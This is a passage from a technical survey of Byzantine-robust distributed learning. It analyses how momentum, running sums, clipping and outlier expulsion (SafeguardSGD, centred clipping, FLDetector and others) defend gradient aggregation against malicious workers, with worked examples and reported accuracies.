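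Larger batches probably made the attack less harmful without helping Krum to reject the attackers. With three attackers among eight workers, the corrected formula from *A Little Is Enough* gives a shift of only about 0.25 standard deviations. In the idealised calculation, Krum chooses an attacker at any shift below 2.24 standard deviations, so it would choose one here at any batch size. But the shift is a multiple of the spread of the honest gradients, so a batch 16 times as large cuts both to a quarter.

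The results for the reversed gradient attack from *Fall of Empires* support this reading. That attack does not shrink with the noise, because its size depends on the gradient itself. With three attackers, accuracy under Krum was 10% at batch sizes of both 32 and 512, no better than guessing among ten classes. With the larger batch, accuracy fell from 83.97% to 79.16% under the median but rose under the geometric median and centred clipping.

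Yang and colleagues also derive the batch size that minimises their upper bound on the average squared gradient for a fixed amount of computation. This batch size increases with the Byzantine fraction and is proportional to $\sigma^{4/3}$ and to the cube root of the total number of gradients, so eight times the computation doubles it. They caution that a smaller bound may not improve accuracy in practice. Larger batches saved time because the workers communicated less often. Training with centred clipping took 2,007 seconds with batches of 32 and 315 with batches of 512.

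More recently, Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, replace ordinary momentum with a double-momentum estimate of the gradient, and report that this makes large batches unnecessary while keeping the method robust. This is useful when gradients take a lot of computation, because averaging reuses gradients the workers have already computed.

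### What the argument assumes

The calculation with $\sigma^2/K$ rests on five assumptions:

- A worker's errors are independent from round to round, so a worker that reused each batch for five rounds would need a window about five times as long.
- The errors have a finite variance, since otherwise there is no $\sigma^2$ to divide by $K$.
- The attackers' bias keeps pointing the same way, because deviations that cancel within the window leave no trace in the average.
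- The same workers remain Byzantine under the same identities, which Karimireddy and colleagues suggest protecting by registering all participants in advance.
- All workers draw on the same data, because otherwise honest averages settle at different values.

Even a random split of one dataset breaks the last assumption slightly. Each worker holds a different finite sample, so the workers' gradients differ a little however long the server averages. After about one pass through a worker's data, averaging has reduced the noise to about the size of these lasting differences, so much longer windows gain little. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, each worker held 6,250 images, and one pass at a batch size of 32 took about 195 rounds.

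### When the variance is not finite

Gradient noise is sometimes heavy-tailed, meaning that most gradients are moderate but a few are enormous. In extreme cases the noise has infinite variance. The average gradient still approaches the true gradient if the noise has a finite mean, but more slowly.

Głowacki, Kulik and Soulier (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent with mini-batching and infinite variance*, analyse this for batches. Suppose that $\mathbb{E}\|e\|^p$ is finite only for some power $p$ between 1 and 2. For the average error $\bar e$ of a batch of $b$ gradients,

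$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\bar e\|^p \le \frac{C}{b^{\,p-1}},$$

where $C$ is a constant. The typical size of the error therefore falls as $b^{-(1-1/p)}$, and the same calculation applies to $K$ rounds. At $p=2$ this is the usual $1/\sqrt{K}$.

| Finite power $p$ | Error left after 25 rounds | Rounds needed to cut the error to a fifth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 25 |
| 1.5 | 34% | 125 |
| 1.2 | 58% | 15,625 |

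Averaging can also make an honest worker look like an attacker. Suppose errors in the ten-worker example are usually about 2, but one honest worker has an error of 100 in a single round. Its average over 25 rounds is off by about 4, ten times the usual 0.4, and stays that way until the bad round leaves the window. The two attackers, whose averages are off by only 2, would look more trustworthy than that worker.

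Infinite variance is an idealisation here, because a worker with a fixed dataset can compute only finitely many different gradients at a given model, which gives them finite variance. Głowacki and colleagues therefore study training that uses each example once, and note that it is unclear what heavy tails mean when training reuses a fixed dataset. The table is still a useful warning for fixed datasets in which a few rare examples account for most of the variance, because many windows will contain none of those examples.

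The usual remedy is clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a threshold $\lambda$:

$$\tilde g = \min\!\Big(1, \frac{\lambda}{\|g\|}\Big)\, g.$$

Clipping makes the average slightly wrong, because it shortens honest gradients too. If all workers draw on the same data, this error is the same for every honest worker and cancels when the server compares them. It still affects the model if the server updates with clipped gradients.

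Even without attackers, ordinary stochastic gradient descent performs worse under infinite variance than methods that limit the length of the gradients or updates. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) compares how many gradients each needs to reach accuracy $\varepsilon$. Ordinary descent needs a number that grows at least as fast as $\varepsilon^{-2p/(p-1)}$, while a version that scales every update to a fixed length needs only about $\varepsilon^{-(2+p/(p-1))}$. At $p=1.5$ the exponents are 6 and 5, and at $p=1.2$ they are 12 and 8.

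Tao and colleagues tested defences against attackers under both kinds of noise. Heavy tails lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.52% to 46.88% with Krum, from 48.21% to 40.34% with the trimmed mean and from 46.41% to 39.12% with the geometric median. The server averaged every vector with its nearest neighbours before applying each rule. They propose clipping each gradient before it enters the worker's momentum and giving every update the same length. When two of the ten workers attacked with *A Little Is Enough*, this raised accuracy by about four percentage points under all three rules.

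Those gains may not come entirely from handling heavy tails. The honest workers in that test held very different data, and in a related test Tao and colleagues use differences in data as a stand-in for heavy tails, so the effects of the two are hard to separate.

They also try clipping the momentum instead of the individual gradients, and conclude that it converges equally fast. Their proof relies on a bound that makes the momentum very short when $\beta$ is close to 1. This bound fails even without noise, because if every gradient is the same vector, the momentum approaches that vector for any $\beta$. The experiments are better evidence, since the two methods reached similar final accuracy, although clipping the momentum sometimes caused larger swings during training. Clipping each gradient is safer in principle, because an enormous gradient then never enters the average.

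## Keeping a running sum for each worker and expelling outliers

SafeguardSGD, a method from Allen-Zhu and colleagues, uses each worker's history to decide which workers to trust, then updates the model with the trusted workers' latest gradients. The server keeps a running sum of each worker's gradients, which takes much less memory than averaging over a sliding window. If a worker's sum strays too far from the others, the server ignores that worker for the rest of training.

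### One round of SafeguardSGD

The server begins by trusting all $n$ workers. It keeps two sums for each of them, one over a short window and one over a long window, and sets a sum back to zero whenever its window ends. In each round:

1. Every trusted worker sends a gradient, and the server adds it to both of that worker's sums.
2. For each window, the server finds a central worker, whose sum lies within a threshold $\tau$ of the sums of more than half the workers.
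3. The server expels any worker whose sum lies more than $2\tau$ from the central worker's sum in either window. The expulsion takes effect in the next round.
4. The server averages the current gradients of the workers it trusted at the start of the round and takes a step.

The factor of two is there because the central worker may itself be Byzantine. The server sets $\tau$ so that any two honest sums lie within $\tau$ of each other. More than half the workers are within $\tau$ of the central worker $c$, and fewer than half are Byzantine, so at least one of those near it, $j$, is honest. For any other honest worker $i$, with $S$ for the sums,

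$$\|S_i - S_c\| \le \|S_i - S_j\| + \|S_j - S_c\| \le 2\tau,$$

so the server keeps every honest worker.

### Why the threshold grows like a square root

Over a window of $K$ rounds, the sum of honest errors grows like $\sqrt{K}$, while the sum of a steady bias grows like $K$. A threshold proportional to $\sqrt{K}$ therefore stays above the honest sums, but the biased sum eventually crosses it.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that no honest error is ever longer than some bound $M$. They also divide every gradient by the number of trusted workers, which rescales all the sums alike. Without that division, their threshold is

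$$\tau = 8M\sqrt{K\,\ln(16nK/p)},$$

where $p$ is a small allowed probability of error.

The threshold $2\tau$ is very cautious. In the ten-worker example, the honest errors are at most 3, and the two attackers send the honest mean minus 2. With $M=3$ and $p=0.01$, the attackers' sums cross $2\tau$ only if the window lasts about 10,900 rounds. A server that expelled workers at four times the typical honest error would catch them after about 16 rounds. Halving the attackers' bias roughly quadruples both round counts.

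### The convex forerunner

The idea comes from Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*. Their method, ByzantineSGD, is for convex losses, in which every local minimum is also a global one. The server keeps each worker's gradient sum over the whole run, along with a single number:

$$A_i = \sum_t \langle g_{i,t},\, x_t - x_1\rangle.$$

To see what the number adds, let $d_t$ be an attacker's deviation from the true gradient in round $t$. In the convex analysis, the harm it does over the run is at most proportional to the size of

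$$\sum_t \langle d_t,\, x_t - x^\star\rangle = \sum_t \langle d_t,\, x_t - x_1\rangle + \Big\langle \sum_t d_t,\; x_1 - x^\star\Big\rangle.$$

The check on $A_i$ limits the first term on the right, and the check on the vector sum limits the second. Neither check requires the server to know the minimum $x^\star$. Suppose an attacker pushes a parameter up whenever it is above its starting value and down whenever it is below. These pushes may cancel in the vector sum, but they all change $A_i$ in the same direction.

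ByzantineSGD expels workers more than $\tau$ from the central worker. The proof that honest workers always survive this check seems to need a limit of $2\tau$, since the central worker may be Byzantine.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, Alistarh and colleagues show that the loss comes within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum after

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 n} + \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

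rounds. They also prove that every method needs at least the last two terms, so no cleverer rule can remove the $\delta^2$. But there is no error floor of the kind that stops permutation-invariant methods, because more rounds always allow a smaller $\varepsilon$.

When the loss is not convex, a defence that keeps one sum for the whole run can miss a short, damaging attack. Allen-Zhu and colleagues attacked ByzantineSGD while it trained ResNet-20. Four of the ten workers multiplied their gradients by $-5$ for five passes over the data and were honest the rest of the time. Over the full run, their total deviation was no larger than an honest worker's, so the server did not catch them. When the attack came early, the weights overflowed within one pass. When it came after the last cut in the learning rate, accuracy fell to 11% within two passes and never recovered above 40%.

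Windows limit such bursts but allow more deviation in total. In a run of 10,000 rounds, a single window allows a total deviation proportional to $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$, which attackers can use all at once. Windows of 100 rounds allow only 10 each, but attackers can use that much in every one of the 100 windows, for a total of 1,000.

### The guarantee for neural networks

For losses that need not be convex, Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that SafeguardSGD reaches $\|\nabla f(x_t)\| \le \varepsilon$ in at least a fixed fraction of the rounds, if the number of rounds is about

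$$T \approx \Big(\delta^2 + \frac{1}{n}\Big)\,\frac{f(x_0) - \min f}{\varepsilon^4},$$

again ignoring constants and logarithms. The $1/n$ is the usual benefit of averaging over more workers, and the $\delta^2$ is the cost of the attackers. If there are fewer than $\sqrt{n}$ attackers, $\delta^2$ is the smaller term and they at most double the bound.

With 12 attackers among 51 workers, $\delta^2$ is 0.055 and $1/n$ is 0.020, so the bound is about 3.8 times what it would be without attackers. Ten times as many workers, with the same Byzantine fraction, would cut the number of rounds by only a quarter, compared with nine tenths if there were no attackers.

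One window is enough for this result. With the second window and a little random noise in each step, the server can also avoid saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some direction. The bound then grows by a factor equal to the number of parameters. The proof needs two window lengths because the model takes longer to leave a saddle point than to make progress on a slope.

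### The assumption of bounded noise

The guarantee depends on $M$, the strict limit on honest errors. Karimireddy and colleagues call this limit unrealistic and point out that it excludes even Gaussian noise, which has no maximum. Allen-Zhu and colleagues partly answer this in a footnote, noting that their results still hold, up to logarithmic factors, if large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. This condition covers Gaussian noise but not heavy-tailed noise.

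The assumption that errors never exceed $M$ matters because expulsion is permanent, and one enormous error can push an honest worker over the threshold. Suppose a server wants a 99% chance of keeping all 39 honest workers at a single check. With the assumption, an allowance of $4.2M\sqrt{K}$ around the true sum is enough, by the inequality that Allen-Zhu and colleagues use. If only the variance is limited, Chebyshev's inequality requires an allowance of $62\sigma\sqrt{K}$. When $M$ is close to $\sigma$, the server would need more than 200 times as many rounds to catch the same bias with this larger allowance.

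### Tests on images

Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine, and ten images per gradient. The short window was one pass over the data, or 500 rounds, and the long window was six passes. Training on the honest workers' gradients alone gave 91.7% accuracy.

They compared SafeguardSGD with single-round rules, including Zeno, which scores each gradient by how much it lowers the loss on a small sample. The table gives final accuracies, each from the best of three learning rates. They tested Krum against only three attackers because it cannot tolerate four among ten workers.

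| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Median | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *A Little Is Enough*, $z=0.3$ | 91.75% | 21.43% | 22.01% | 22.40% | 33.42% |
| Reversed gradient | 92.08% | 22.00% | 59.65% | 70.87% | 22.40% |
| Flipped labels | 92.44% | 31.93% | 83.07% | 83.52% | 91.66% |
| Gradient from 1,000 rounds ago | 91.42% | 29.43% | 74.36% | 79.29% | 77.27% |
| Reversed gradient times 0.6 | 89.26% | 21.44% | 23.12% | 28.66% | 74.46% |
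| Reversed gradient times 0.7 | 92.08% | 21.61% | 19.95% | 24.52% | 33.36% |

Under *A Little Is Enough*, the server expelled all four attackers within 150 rounds. At round 100 the honest workers' sums were 5.3 to 6.3 apart, while each attacker's sum was at least 12.5 from any honest one. This fits the simple model of independent errors, which gives the ratio of the two distances as

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+z^2K}{2}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+0.09\cdot 100}{2}} \approx 2.2.$$

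In another run, the attackers behaved honestly for the first half pass. Until then, their distance from the central worker grew like the square root of the number of rounds, as an honest worker's did. Once the attack started, the distance grew linearly, and the server soon caught them.

The results for flipped labels and old gradients are less informative about detection, because the server caught no attackers in those tests. It averaged all ten gradients, which did no harm. The other rules lost accuracy partly because they discard so much. Krum and this version of the geometric median each return a single gradient, based on ten images. Even against the reversed gradient, plain averaging reached 81.4%, better than any of the single-round rules.

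Allen-Zhu and colleagues designed the last two attacks in the table against their own method. A factor of 0.6 was small enough that the server never expelled anyone. The average then kept the right direction but only 36% of its length, since $(6 - 4\cdot 0.6)/10 = 0.36$. Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 68.0% to 60.0%. With a factor of 0.7, the server began to catch attackers. On CIFAR-100, the version with two windows caught two attackers in each of three runs and reached 64.91% accuracy, while the version with one window caught only one attacker in three runs and reached 59.84%.

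Attackers who send reversed gradients can go unnoticed partly because a reversed gradient changes direction as the true gradient does, so some of the deviation probably cancels in the running sum.

### One bad gradient is enough

In SafeguardSGD, the server still uses a worker's gradient in the round in which it decides to expel that worker. Karimireddy and colleagues exploited this by having four of ten workers send random vectors with a standard deviation of $10^8$. The server expelled the attackers one round too late, and training never recovered. Centred clipping withstood the same attack even without momentum.

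This flaw is easy to repair. In ByzantineSGD, the server also compares each new gradient with the others from the same round and removes any outliers before taking the step. In their theory for SafeguardSGD, Allen-Zhu and colleagues assume that no attacker sends such a vector. They mention that the same check could be added to SafeguardSGD, but Algorithm 1 in their paper doesn't include it.

Karimireddy and colleagues also object that the thresholds need tuning for each attack, which a server cannot do against an attacker who adapts. Their objection seems to concern an earlier version of the paper. In the final version, the server measures the distance from each worker's sum to the sixth-nearest of the ten sums, counting its own, then takes the smallest of these distances and expels workers beyond 1.5 times that distance. The rule still has a minimum distance of 5, chosen to suit these networks,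 so a different model may need another value.

### Memory, expulsion and resets

For 51 workers and a million four-byte parameters, two sums per worker take about 0.4 gigabytes, compared with 5.1 for a sliding window of 25 rounds. The memory for the sums does not grow with the window. In theory the computation grows only in proportion to the number of workers $n$, but the practical rule compares every pair of sums, so its computation grows with $n^2$, like Krum's.

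Karimireddy and colleagues call permanent expulsion "a decision of high risk". Expelling one honest worker only makes the average slightly noisier if all workers draw on the same data, but if that worker holds rare examples, the model may never learn from them. A machine that fails for a while and then recovers also stays expelled.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore tested a version in which the server readmits everyone at the end of each long window. Accuracy remained good under *A Little Is Enough*. If the server needs at most 150 rounds to catch the readmitted attackers, they are active for no more than 5% of a 3,000-round window. With much shorter windows, they would be active for a larger share of the time, and weaker biases might go undetected. With longer windows, an honest worker expelled by mistake would have to wait longer to return. Karimireddy and colleagues criticise the resets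 for this sensitivity to window length.

### Conflict with secure aggregation

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic technique that lets a server compute the sum of the workers' vectors without seeing any individual one. It protects workers' data, since a gradient can reveal a good deal about the examples used to compute it. But a server that sees only the total cannot keep a running sum for each worker. It also cannot use Krum or the median, which need the individual vectors too. Karimireddy and colleagues present centred clipping as compatible with secure aggregation.

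*Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) describes two attempts at a compromise. In PEAR, the server weights updates by similarity measures computed under encryption. FedGT borrows from group testing, in which a laboratory finds a few infected people by testing pooled samples.

### Checking a worker against its own past

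A server can also compare a worker with its own earlier behaviour. In *FLDetector* (2022), the server predicts each worker's next update from the previous one and the change in the model:

$$\hat g_{i,t} = g_{i,t-1} + H\,(x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

Here $H$ approximates the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the model moves. The server averages each worker's prediction errors over recent rounds, groups workers by this average, removes the suspicious group and restarts training. The paper reports accurate detection under several strong attacks, and accurate models after training with the remaining workers and a robust rule.

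A steady bias is hard to catch this way because it doesn't add to the prediction error. In the ten-worker example $H$ is 0.2, so if the model moves from 5 to 4.9, the server expects a worker who sent 4 to send 3.98 next. An honest worker draws a new batch, so its typical prediction error is $\sqrt{2}\cdot 2 \approx 2.8$. An attacker who sends the honest mean minus 2 has an error of only about 1, because the mean of eight gradients is less noisy. The attackers would look more trustworthy than the honest workers. Larger batches reduce the honest workers' errors but leave the bias just as steady.

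*Protecting Federated Learning from Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks* (2023), which presents a competing detector, identifies two other weaknesses. The server uses one $H$ for all workers, which fits poorly when their data differ a lot. The score also averages over past rounds, so a worker with a good record can turn malicious without being noticed at once. *FedRecover* (2022) also found a shared Hessian inadequate, though for repairing a model after an attack, where using one could leave accuracy close to random guessing.

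### Short and long histories

*Long-Short History of Gradients is All You Need* uses both an average of each worker's last three updates and a sum of all its updates, so the server stores four vectors per worker. The server uses the average to find workers who reverse their gradients or add random noise. It then splits the remaining workers into two clusters by their sums and treats the smaller cluster as attackers with a specific target, such as making the model mistake one digit for another. Honest workers with poor data, such as blurred images, stay in training at half weight.

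In tests with 40 workers holding different data, raising the malicious share from 12.5% to 47.5% lowered this method's accuracy by about half a percentage point on MNIST and by at most 1.5 points on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. The geometric median lost between 9 and 13 points. The best competing rule came within 1.3 points of this method's accuracy on MNIST and within 1.5 on Fashion-MNIST.

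None of the attacks in these tests was designed to hide within the spread of honest gradients, and the paper acknowledges that stealthier attackers may escape. Averaging over three rounds reduces the noise by a factor of only 1.7. The clustering also always produces two groups, so when there are no targeted attackers, the server discards the honest workers in the smaller group.

### Watching the loss instead

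Bhaskar and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. Each worker reports its training loss $\ell$, and the server calculates the relative change since the previous round,

$$\frac{|\ell_{i,t} - \ell_{i,t-1}|}{\ell_{i,t-1}}.$$

The defence marks a worker as suspect if the loss jumps, or if it barely changes while still high. A suspect keeps taking part at reduced weight and regains full weight after several normal rounds, so wrongly suspecting an honest worker does less lasting damage than in SafeguardSGD.

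Bhaskar and colleagues tested this on MNIST with five workers, one of them malicious, for 20 rounds. Accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The malicious worker reported false losses, but plain averaging does not use reported losses, so false reports alone cannot explain the 41%. The paper does not make clear what else that worker did.

The larger weakness is that the server has to trust what each worker reports. An attacker can send a biased gradient together with a plausible, steadily falling loss, and the method doesn't check one against the other.

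## Sending momentum instead of raw gradients

SafeguardSGD and similar methods require the server to keep a record of each worker, but the workers can keep these records themselves. Each honest worker sends its momentum, an average of its own gradients that gives recent ones more weight, and the server applies an ordinary single-round rule to the vectors it receives. The server stores nothing extra, and each worker stores one vector, which takes up about 4 megabytes for a million parameters.

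### How much noise momentum removes

Starting from $m_0 = 0$, the worker updates its momentum every round. Written out in full, the result is a weighted sum of all its past gradients:

$$m_t = (1-\beta)\,g_t + \beta\, m_{t-1} = (1-\beta)\sum_{s=0}^{t-1}\beta^s g_{t-s}.$$

The errors in different rounds are independent, so their variances add up with squared weights. After many rounds the noise in the momentum is

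$$(1-\beta)^2\,(1+\beta^2+\beta^4+\dots)\,\sigma^2 = \frac{(1-\beta)^2}{1-\beta^2}\,\sigma^2 = \frac{1-\beta}{1+\beta}\,\sigma^2.$$

The factor is $1/19$ at $\beta = 0.9$ and $1/199$ at $\beta = 0.99$. In the ten-worker example, where $\sigma = 2$, an honest worker's typical error falls to 0.46 and 0.14 respectively. Karimireddy and colleagues give the factor as $1-\beta$, an upper bound nearly twice the true value.

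A plain average over $K = (1+\beta)/(1-\beta)$ rounds leaves the same noise as momentum. For $\beta = 0.9$, $K$ is 19, and a 19-round window also has the same staleness as momentum. Momentum therefore trades noise against staleness as a sliding window does, but without storing the window's gradients.

The full reduction takes many rounds. With $\beta = 0.99$ and a constant true gradient, the variance-to-norm ratio falls only to a tenth of its initial value after 10 rounds and to $1/92$ after 100.

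Attackers can send any vector in place of momentum, and the server has no record to check it against. But momentum brings the honest vectors much closer together, so the attackers' vectors must be closer to them to pass as honest. In the example with 51 workers, 12 of them Byzantine, Krum selects the attackers' vector only if its bias is below a limit, which is $1.36\,\sigma$ when workers send raw gradients, $0.31\,\sigma$ when they send momentum with $\beta = 0.9$, and $0.10\,\sigma$ with $\beta = 0.99$.

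The attackers can use that whole allowance in every round, so a fixed $\beta$ lowers the error floor without removing it. The excess loss from a steady bias is proportional to the square of the bias, so $\beta = 0.9$ cuts the worst-case excess loss to $1/19$ of its value with raw gradients. To remove the floor, $\beta$ has to approach 1 as training gets longer. The lower bound for permutation-invariant methods does not rule this out, because shuffling gradients among the workers would change every momentum vector.

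### Why the workers have to do the averaging

In ordinary training, the server usually computes momentum after aggregating the workers' gradients. If it aggregates with a plain average, the average of the workers' momenta equals the momentum of the averaged gradients, so the order doesn't matter. The order does matter with a non-linear rule such as the median. Suppose three workers send 0, 0 and 3 in one round and 3, 0 and 0 in the next. The median is 0 in both rounds, so the medians average to 0. If each worker's values are averaged over the two rounds first, the results are 1.5, 0 and 1.5, and their median is 1.5.

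If the server averages over rounds only after applying its selection rule, it has to choose among vectors that still carry their full noise. Suppose the 12 attackers among 51 workers all send the honest mean shifted by $\sigma$. Krum selects their vector every round, so server momentum produces a smoother result that is still off by $\sigma$. If the workers instead send momentum with $\beta = 0.9$, the same shift is more than three times Krum's limit, and the server selects an honest worker's vector.

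Some recent methods still put momentum at the server, for other reasons. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *A Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Nesterov's Momentum*, want devices that take part only now and then to keep no history at all. Their server first aggregates the raw gradients into a vector $r_t$ and then computes

$$z_{t+1} = \beta z_t + r_t, \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t - \eta\,(\beta z_{t+1} + r_t),$$

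where $\eta$ is the step size. Nesterov's version of momentum gives the newest vector extra weight. The aim is to reach a good model in fewer rounds, and Xu and colleagues state plainly that momentum of this kind cannot lower the error floor that the aggregation rule sets.

Their theorem does not prove that the method is faster either. For every step size $\eta$ and $\beta$ it allows, their bound is at least as good for training without momentum at a step size of $\eta/(1-\beta)$. The evidence for speed comes from experiments. With Krum and similar data on every worker, the method reached the highest peak accuracy on CIFAR-10 in all their settings, ahead of worker momentum. However, the attacks in that comparison were reversed gradients and flipped labels, while worker momentum mainly defends against small, steady biases.

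In a separate MNIST test that included such biases, accuracy collapsed under the *A Little Is Enough* attack for Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan, even with server momentum. Only centred clipping reached high accuracy under all four of the stealthier attacks tested.

### More variance but a lower ratio

Many programs leave out the factor $1-\beta$ and simply add up the fading gradients:

$$G_t = \sum_{u=0}^{t}\beta^{t-u} g_u.$$

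El-Mhamdi and colleagues analyse this version, which they proposed to meet the noise condition that Krum and similar rules need. Sending the sum increases the variance, since each vector contains the noise of many rounds. At $\beta = 0.9$ the variance is 5.3 times that of a single gradient. But if the true gradient stays the same, the sum is ten times as long as one gradient, so its squared length is 100 times as large. The variance-to-norm ratio therefore falls to $5.3/100$, or $1/19$, of its value for a single gradient, the same factor as before. Including $1-\beta$ would shrink the variance and the squared length equally and leave the ratio unchanged.

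The argument depends on successive true gradients pointing the same way. El-Mhamdi and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call straightness,

$$s_u = 2\sum_{v<u}\beta^{u-v}\,\langle \nabla f(x_u), \nabla f(x_v)\rangle.$$

It enters the ratio through the squared length of the true part of $G_t$, which is

$$\sum_{u=0}^{t}\beta^{2(t-u)}\big(\|\nabla f(x_u)\|^2 + s_u\big).$$

When the gradients point in similar directions, $s_u$ is positive and the sum grows quickly, but $s_u$ becomes negative if they reverse direction. The table gives three simple cases at $\beta = 0.9$, with gradients of constant length and constant noise.

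| Successive true gradients | Variance, relative to one gradient | Squared length, relative to one gradient | Variance-to-norm ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 5.3 | 100 | falls to $1/19$ |
| All perpendicular | 5.3 | 5.3 | unchanged |
| Reversing every round | 5.3 | 0.28 | rises 19-fold |

A model that jumps back and forth across a minimum is close to the case in the last row, so El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn that momentum can sometimes harm robustness. In their runs, straightness was positive and rising for roughly the first dozen steps, then fluctuated between positive and negative values. They advise setting $\beta$ as high and the learning rate as low as training without attackers allows, since small steps keep successive gradients similar. The reversed gradient attack may even be counterproductive here, because slowing the model down straightens its path.

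Comparisons between workers are safer than the ratio because the true part of the momentum is common to all workers and cancels, as it does in a plain average over rounds. In the scaled version, the spread among honest workers shrinks to $1/19$ even if the path is crooked. But a crooked path weakens the common signal, so a bias that fits within the reduced spread may still outweigh that signal.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues tested the idea by moving momentum from the server to the workers and changing nothing else. On MNIST, with 12 attackers among 51 workers and $\beta = 0.9$, *A Little Is Enough* cut the highest accuracy by about 15% when the server computed the momentum. With worker momentum and Bulyan, the attack cut it by only 1%. On CIFAR-10, with five attackers among 25 workers and $\beta = 0.99$, worker momentum raised accuracy with the median by about 50%. Accuracy did not consistently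 improve only with Krum against the reversed gradient, when nearly half the workers were Byzantine.

The final version of the study covers 736 configurations, each run with five random seeds. El Mhamdi and colleagues single out those in which the attack lowered the highest accuracy by at least 20%. Worker momentum raised accuracy in all of these, and by at least 20% in more than 60% of them. These figures use the highest accuracy reached at any point in a run, so a model whose accuracy later collapses can still score well.

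### Centred clipping

Worker momentum works with many aggregation rules, but Karimireddy and colleagues designed centred clipping to go with it. The server starts from a guess $v$, normally the previous round's update, and takes three steps:

1. The server subtracts $v$ from each worker's vector $m_i$.
2. If the difference is longer than a radius $\tau$, the server shortens it to length $\tau$.
3. The server averages the differences and adds the result to $v$.

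In one formula,

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(m_i - v)\,\min\!\Big(1, \frac{\tau}{\|m_i - v\|}\Big).$$

The server can repeat these steps with the new $v$, but one pass is usually enough. The computation grows only linearly with $n$, and the server doesn't discard any vectors.

In the ten-worker example with raw gradients, $v = 1$ and $\tau = 2$, suppose the ninth worker sends 1 and the tenth sends $-109$. The server shortens the tenth worker's difference from $-110$ to $-2$. It also shortens the honest differences of 3 and $-3$ to 2 and $-2$, which cancel. The result is 0.8, whereas the plain average is $-10$. If both attackers send $-1$ instead, their differences are exactly $-2$, so the server does not shorten them. The result is then 0.6, the same as the plain average and better than the median, the trimmed mean or Krum.

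By itself, the rule does no better than averaging against a hidden bias. With momentum, the server can use a smaller radius. At $\beta = 0.9$, the honest vectors lie about 0.46 from the true gradient. If the server sets $\tau = 0.46$, two attackers can move the result by at most $2\cdot 0.46/10 \approx 0.09$ a round, compared with 0.4 without momentum.

In practice, Karimireddy and colleagues multiply the radius $\tau$ by $1-\beta$ when the workers send scaled momentum. At $\beta = 0.9$ the radius shrinks to a tenth, while the spread of the honest vectors falls only to 0.23 of its former size, so the radius is 2.3 times tighter relative to the spread than without momentum. At $\beta = 0.99$ it is seven times tighter. A tight radius limits attackers, but it also shortens honest vectors, so the update may lag when the true gradient changes.

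Because the rule uses every vector, it also got past the 75% ceiling that stopped the median and Krum on imbalanced MNIST.

Its guarantee is weaker than its test results. For a Byzantine fraction of at most 0.1, Karimireddy and colleagues prove that after $l$ passes

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|v_l - \bar m\|^2 \le 3\,(9.7\,\delta)^l\, \mathbb{E}\,\|v_0 - \bar m\|^2 + 4000\,\delta\rho^2,$$

where $\bar m$ is the honest mean and $\rho^2$ bounds the expected squared distance between two honest vectors. At $\delta = 0.1$ the last term allows an error 20 times as large as $\rho$. Picking an honest vector at random would do far better than that. They did not try to optimise the constants, so the theorem is best read as a proof that the error shrinks with $\delta$ and $\rho$. It does not cover the running example, in which a fifth of the workers are Byzantine.

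Farhadkhani and colleagues add the practical objection that the server has to know the size of the noise in advance to set the radius. It also needs a starting guess with a known error, while Krum and the medians need neither.

### Convergence with any robust rule

Karimireddy and colleagues' convergence theorem applies to any aggregation rule whose squared error is at most $c\,\delta\rho^2$ for some constant $c$. Momentum makes $\rho^2$ proportional to $(1-\beta)\sigma^2$, so the error of the rule vanishes as $\beta$ approaches 1. Staleness grows at the same time, because the average gradient in the momentum is about $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds old. The theorem balances the two by setting

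$$1-\beta = 8L\eta,$$

where $L$ is the greatest curvature. One step changes the gradient by at most $L\eta$ times the length of the update. Over $1/(8L\eta)$ rounds, the change is at most about an eighth of a typical update, which training can tolerate.

The step size $\eta$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$ in a run of $T$ rounds, so a run four times as long calls for half the step size and half the value of $1-\beta$. More attackers also call for smaller steps and a higher $\beta$. Ignoring constants and smaller terms, the result is

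$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla f(x_{t-1})\|^2 \;\lesssim\; \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+\delta\Big)}.$$

The right-hand side goes to zero as $T$ grows, so there is no error floor. Without attackers, it is the usual rate for $n$ workers. With $f$ attackers, the number of rounds needed for a given accuracy rises by a factor of $1+\delta n$, or $1+f$. For 12 attackers among 51 workers, this factor is 13, compared with 3.8 for SafeguardSGD.

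SafeguardSGD's bound contains $\delta^2$ where this one contains $\delta$, because SafeguardSGD assumes that no honest error ever exceeds a fixed limit. The server can then clip at that limit, so a fraction $\delta$ of attackers can move the average by only $\delta$ times the limit, which gives $\delta^2$ when squared. Karimireddy and colleagues assume only that the variance is finite, and this weaker assumption leads to the larger term.

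Their theorem leaves out Krum and the median, because a rule with error $c\,\delta\rho^2$ has to return the exact average when $\delta = 0$, and neither does. Farhadkhani and colleagues closed this gap in 2022. They call a rule $(f,\lambda)$-resilient if, for every group $S$ of $n-f$ vectors with mean $\bar x_S$,

$$\|F(x_1,\dots,x_n) - \bar x_S\| \le \lambda \max_{i,j\in S}\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

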